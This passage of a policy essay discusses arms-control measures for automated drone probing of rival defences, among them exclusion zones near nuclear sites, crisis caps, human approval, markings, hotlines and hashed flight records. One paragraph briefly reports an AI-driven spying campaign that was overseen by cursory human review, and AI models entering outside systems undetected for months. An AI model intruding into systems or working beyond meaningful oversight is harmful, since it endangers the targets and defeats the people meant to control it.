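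American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not limit one that tests the defences of a nuclear warning radar or warns leaders that an attack is coming.

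The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to such systems and asked states for their views. A year later the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution legally binds states.

The REAIM conferences on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, supported a document whose provisions included human control over nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

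None of these commitments limits probing. The 2014 memorandum comes closest because it covers how a reconnaissance aircraft and the fighter that intercepts it should behave.

### Proposals for uncrewed and autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces. States would share information about where they planned to use these craft and would use a hotline to handle incidents as they happened. They also suggest marking systems to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of some disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre offer these as ideas to examine and don't recommend any of them outright.

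Horowitz and Scharre propose rules about outward behaviour. For example, a defender can see on radar whether a drone came within 20 kilometres of the coast. This is a good answer to the main technical objection, that nobody can inspect a rival's software as an inspector might count missiles on a ship. Even an inspector who saw the code could not be sure that it stayed the same, since an engineer can replace it in minutes. Such rules would not solve the whole problem, because a drone that follows them in peacetime may have different instructions for a crisis.

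In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a former US submarine officer, considers how the United States and China could reduce this risk. Shugart notes that a rival can usually observe an uncrewed aircraft's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, but not whether a person is controlling it, what would make it fire or, sometimes, which state owns it. He recommends amending existing agreements to cover uncrewed craft, giving them standard radio frequencies and signals, and creating a way to show that an operator has lost control of one. Other measures would set exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft and ban nuclear weapons from all uncrewed craft.

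Shugart recognises that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. If the craft is autonomous, its reactions reveal its programming. Published rules could make drones easier to exploit, because a rival that knows a drone must turn away at a certain distance can force it to change course whenever it likes. States would therefore have to keep some behaviour unpredictable, which limits how reassuring the rules can be.

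The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has mainly mapped the risks that such measures should address. In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas separates failures of the technology, such as unreliable or hacked software, from its effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. Better testing helps mainly with the technical failures.

For computer networks, James Acton has proposed that China, Russia and the United States agree not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would cover the most dangerous targets, but it shares a weakness with the 1989 agreement. If the rule bans only interference, spies can keep breaking in, and a defender who discovers an intrusion still has to wonder whether sabotage will follow. Banning every intrusion would require governments to give up intelligence they value highly. No country could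 confirm that the others were complying, because a successful intrusion stays hidden. A state might still comply, since it would also suffer if its own software set off a nuclear alert.

### Five limits on automated probing

These proposals mostly concern accidental encounters between uncrewed craft, so they need some additions to cover deliberate probing. The table distinguishes between measures researchers have proposed and measures inferred from the dangers of probing.

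| Limit | Origin | Can one state adopt it alone? | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes near nuclear-linked sites | Horowitz and Scharre, and Shugart, propose exclusion zones; applying them to nuclear-linked sites is an inference | Yes | Partly, by radar |
| Fewer probes in a crisis | Inference | Yes | Partly, by counting those it detects |
| Human approval of each new kind of probe | Inference | Yes | No |
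| Notification and marking | Horowitz and Scharre; Shugart | Yes | Yes, if the craft comes close enough |
| A hotline, with records of each probe | Horowitz and Scharre propose the hotline; the records are an inference | Records only | Partly |

### Keeping probes away from nuclear forces

A learning system could keep returning to nuclear sites because they respond strongly to probes. An exclusion zone around these sites would prevent this. A 30-kilometre zone would give the defender ten minutes' warning of a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour. Long-range drones would need a wider zone, because a drone that loses its satellite signal can drift by tens of kilometres.

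A rival could use a list of protected sites to choose targets. This matters little for large fixed radars, which are already easy to find, but a good deal for hidden sites. A state could disguise its hidden sites by protecting ordinary ones as well. Suppose that two of its 100 military sites have a secret nuclear function. If it protects only those two, it reveals them. If it protects 20 sites including those two, the rival can infer only a 10% chance that any given protected site is nuclear, up from 2% without the list. However, the rival must then stay away from 18 ordinary sites, and it may suspect that the defender is using the rule to shelter its conventional forces.

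India and Pakistan offer a precedent. In an agreement signed in 1988, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every January. They have kept up the exchange through several crises, including the one in May 2025. But the lists cover power stations, reactors and fuel plants, not the weapons sites and command centres that would matter most in a war. A separate 1991 agreement bars combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, from flying within ten kilometres of the other country's airspace, but it did not stop the drone raids of 2025.

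If the prober instead draws up a private list from its own intelligence, it will miss some sites, but the rival does not have to reveal anything.

### Fewer probes in a crisis

Limiting the number of probes could reduce both the risk of a clash and the danger that a defender will count many linked flights as separate warnings. If a state sends 100 probes a month and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident, the monthly risk is about 10%. If a crisis raises the chance per probe to one in 100, the state would have to cut its probes to ten a month to keep the monthly risk at that level.

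A government will be reluctant to accept the limit because a crisis is when it most wants to know what its rival's air defences are doing. An abrupt halt to the flights can also cause alarm, because armed forces often go quiet before an attack. The state could reduce that danger by announcing beforehand that it will stop its flights whenever, say, either side calls up reserves, so that the reason for the halt is clear.

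Checking compliance is difficult but not impossible. Shugart says that a rival cannot readily verify the number of uncrewed craft in an area, because many are small and hard to detect. A defender can still count the drones its radars detect, and undetected drones cause no alarm. The limit should cover both single drones and the size of groups, or a state could comply by sending one very large wave.

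### Human approval of each new kind of probe

Requiring a person to approve each new kind of probe is meant to stop software that discovers an alarming manoeuvre from repeating it at other bases. It also allows a government to say who ordered the flight if a rival asks.

Approval can become a formality. In the spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, a person spent between two and ten minutes reviewing hours of the software's work. The number of possible probes makes such cursory review more likely. If a flight can vary in height, speed, direction, group size and distance from the border, with three settings for each, there are 243 combinations. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 40 hours. Having officers approve perhaps ten combinations in advance, and the software reject the rest, would be more practical.

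Whether a probe counts as a new kind should depend on what the defender sees. A change in the software's route that seems minor to the programmer might turn a flight along the coast into one aimed straight at a missile base, which the radar crew would see as a different event. The reviewers should therefore include someone who knows the rival's armed forces well and whose job is to argue that the rival will misread the flight.

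Rivals cannot check any of this, so the rule would not reassure them, but it would make the prober's own mistakes less likely.

### Notice and markings

Advance notice conflicts with the purpose of probing. A defender that knows when a flight is coming can switch off its best radars or stage a false reaction. The three to five days' notice in the 1972 agreement would make most probes pointless, and a state that values surprise won't give it.

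Less precise notice might be acceptable. A government could tell its rival that uncrewed flights will take place in a certain region during a certain month, without giving times or routes. The rival would then have less reason to take the first flight for an attack. Confidentiality would also help. One model is the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014), a companion to the encounter rules with China, which says that neither side should show the other's notifications to third parties without written consent. It covers policy announcements, though, not individual flights.

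Markings such as lights or a radio broadcast could identify a drone as unarmed and name its owner, but an attacker could copy them. As Horowitz and Scharre write, such markings work only if states have strong incentives to send truthful signals. A false marking might give an attacker a few extra minutes, which is a strong incentive to lie at the start of a war. Markings are therefore more useful in peacetime, when the worry is a collision or a misunderstanding, than when a surprise attack seems possible.

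Notifying the other side works best for drones that go astray, because the owner has no reason to hide the error. Belarus warned Poland about the drones that crossed its border in September 2025, and Ukraine told Lithuania in October 2026 that it had lost contact with one of its drones. Shugart's proposed signal for loss of control would make such warnings quicker. That signal would not help if false satellite signals had diverted the drone, because its navigation system and its operator might both fail to detect that it was off course.

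### Records and hotlines

A hotline lets a government ask about a probe before it responds. The government that sent the probe can answer more reliably if it keeps a record of each flight, because without one it may not know what its software did. Anthropic, for example, took about eight months to identify one of the incidents in which its AI models had entered outside systems.

Sharing records would normally reveal what the prober had learned, but a standard cryptographic method could limit this. After each flight, the prober would compute a short digital fingerprint of the flight's record, which would change completely if anyone altered a single character of the record. The prober would combine each day's fingerprints into one and send that to the rival, who could learn nothing about the flights from it. If a flight later caused an incident, the prober could hand over only that flight's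 record, and the rival could check it against the combined fingerprint. For a day with 1,000 flights, the check would require about ten extra fingerprints. The rival could then confirm that nobody had changed the record after the incident, but not that it was true when the prober made it, so a state planning an attack could prepare false records.

Hotlines are most likely to fail when governments most need them. Beijing has withdrawn military contact when displeased, and contact between Washington and Moscow lapsed shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hotlines are also slow compared with machines. Two automated systems that exchange a reply every ten seconds would exchange 60 during a ten-minute call between officials.

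Even a successful call may not stop a drone, because, as Horowitz and Scharre warn, operators cannot recall an autonomous craft that has lost its communication link. Designers could program a probing drone to turn back whenever the link fails. A defender could then end a probe by jamming it, so a prober that wants to test the defender's jamming would dislike the rule.

### What one state can do alone

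A state that probes its rival's defences can adopt most of these limits without an agreement. It can keep a private list of places to avoid, cut its flights in a crisis, approve manoeuvres in advance and store its records. It would lose some information but be less likely to start a war by accident. However, the rival does not know about private limits and may stay just as frightened.

Shugart recommends that the United States, together with allies, begin by publicly declaring its own rules for uncrewed craft while keeping the right to suspend them. That right makes it easier for the United States to commit to the rules, but it also makes the commitment less reassuring to rivals. Shugart accepts that either side might set the measures aside in a serious crisis, and expects them to be more useful for preventing one.

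Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could declare that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every state followed this rule, none of the machines should ever start shooting. But the rule depends on the machines correctly detecting when they have been fired on. Suppose craft from two rivals meet 1,000 times, and each craft has a one-in-10,000 chance per meeting of falsely detecting an attack. The chance of at least one mistaken shot is then about 18%. A safer rule for a drone sent to probe would be never to fire back, since losing the drone would matter little.

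Defenders can also reduce the risk without an agreement. They can let automatic weapons shoot down drones over their own territory but require a person to approve any strike on the launch site. They can move nuclear communications onto separate lines so that probes of ordinary air defences don't reach them, though this is expensive and takes years. They can also ask a rival about a strange flight before responding to it, and they lose nothing by asking if the flight was harmless.

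Even a rule that governments later break may do some good. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border. The agreement did not prevent deadly clashes there in 2020, but the soldiers generally kept to the rule against firearms and fought mostly with fists and clubs, which probably saved lives. But Shugart notes that a state may also treat a broken rule as grounds for a harsher response. A limit on probing would be safer if both governments decided beforehand to respond to a violation first with a telephone call.
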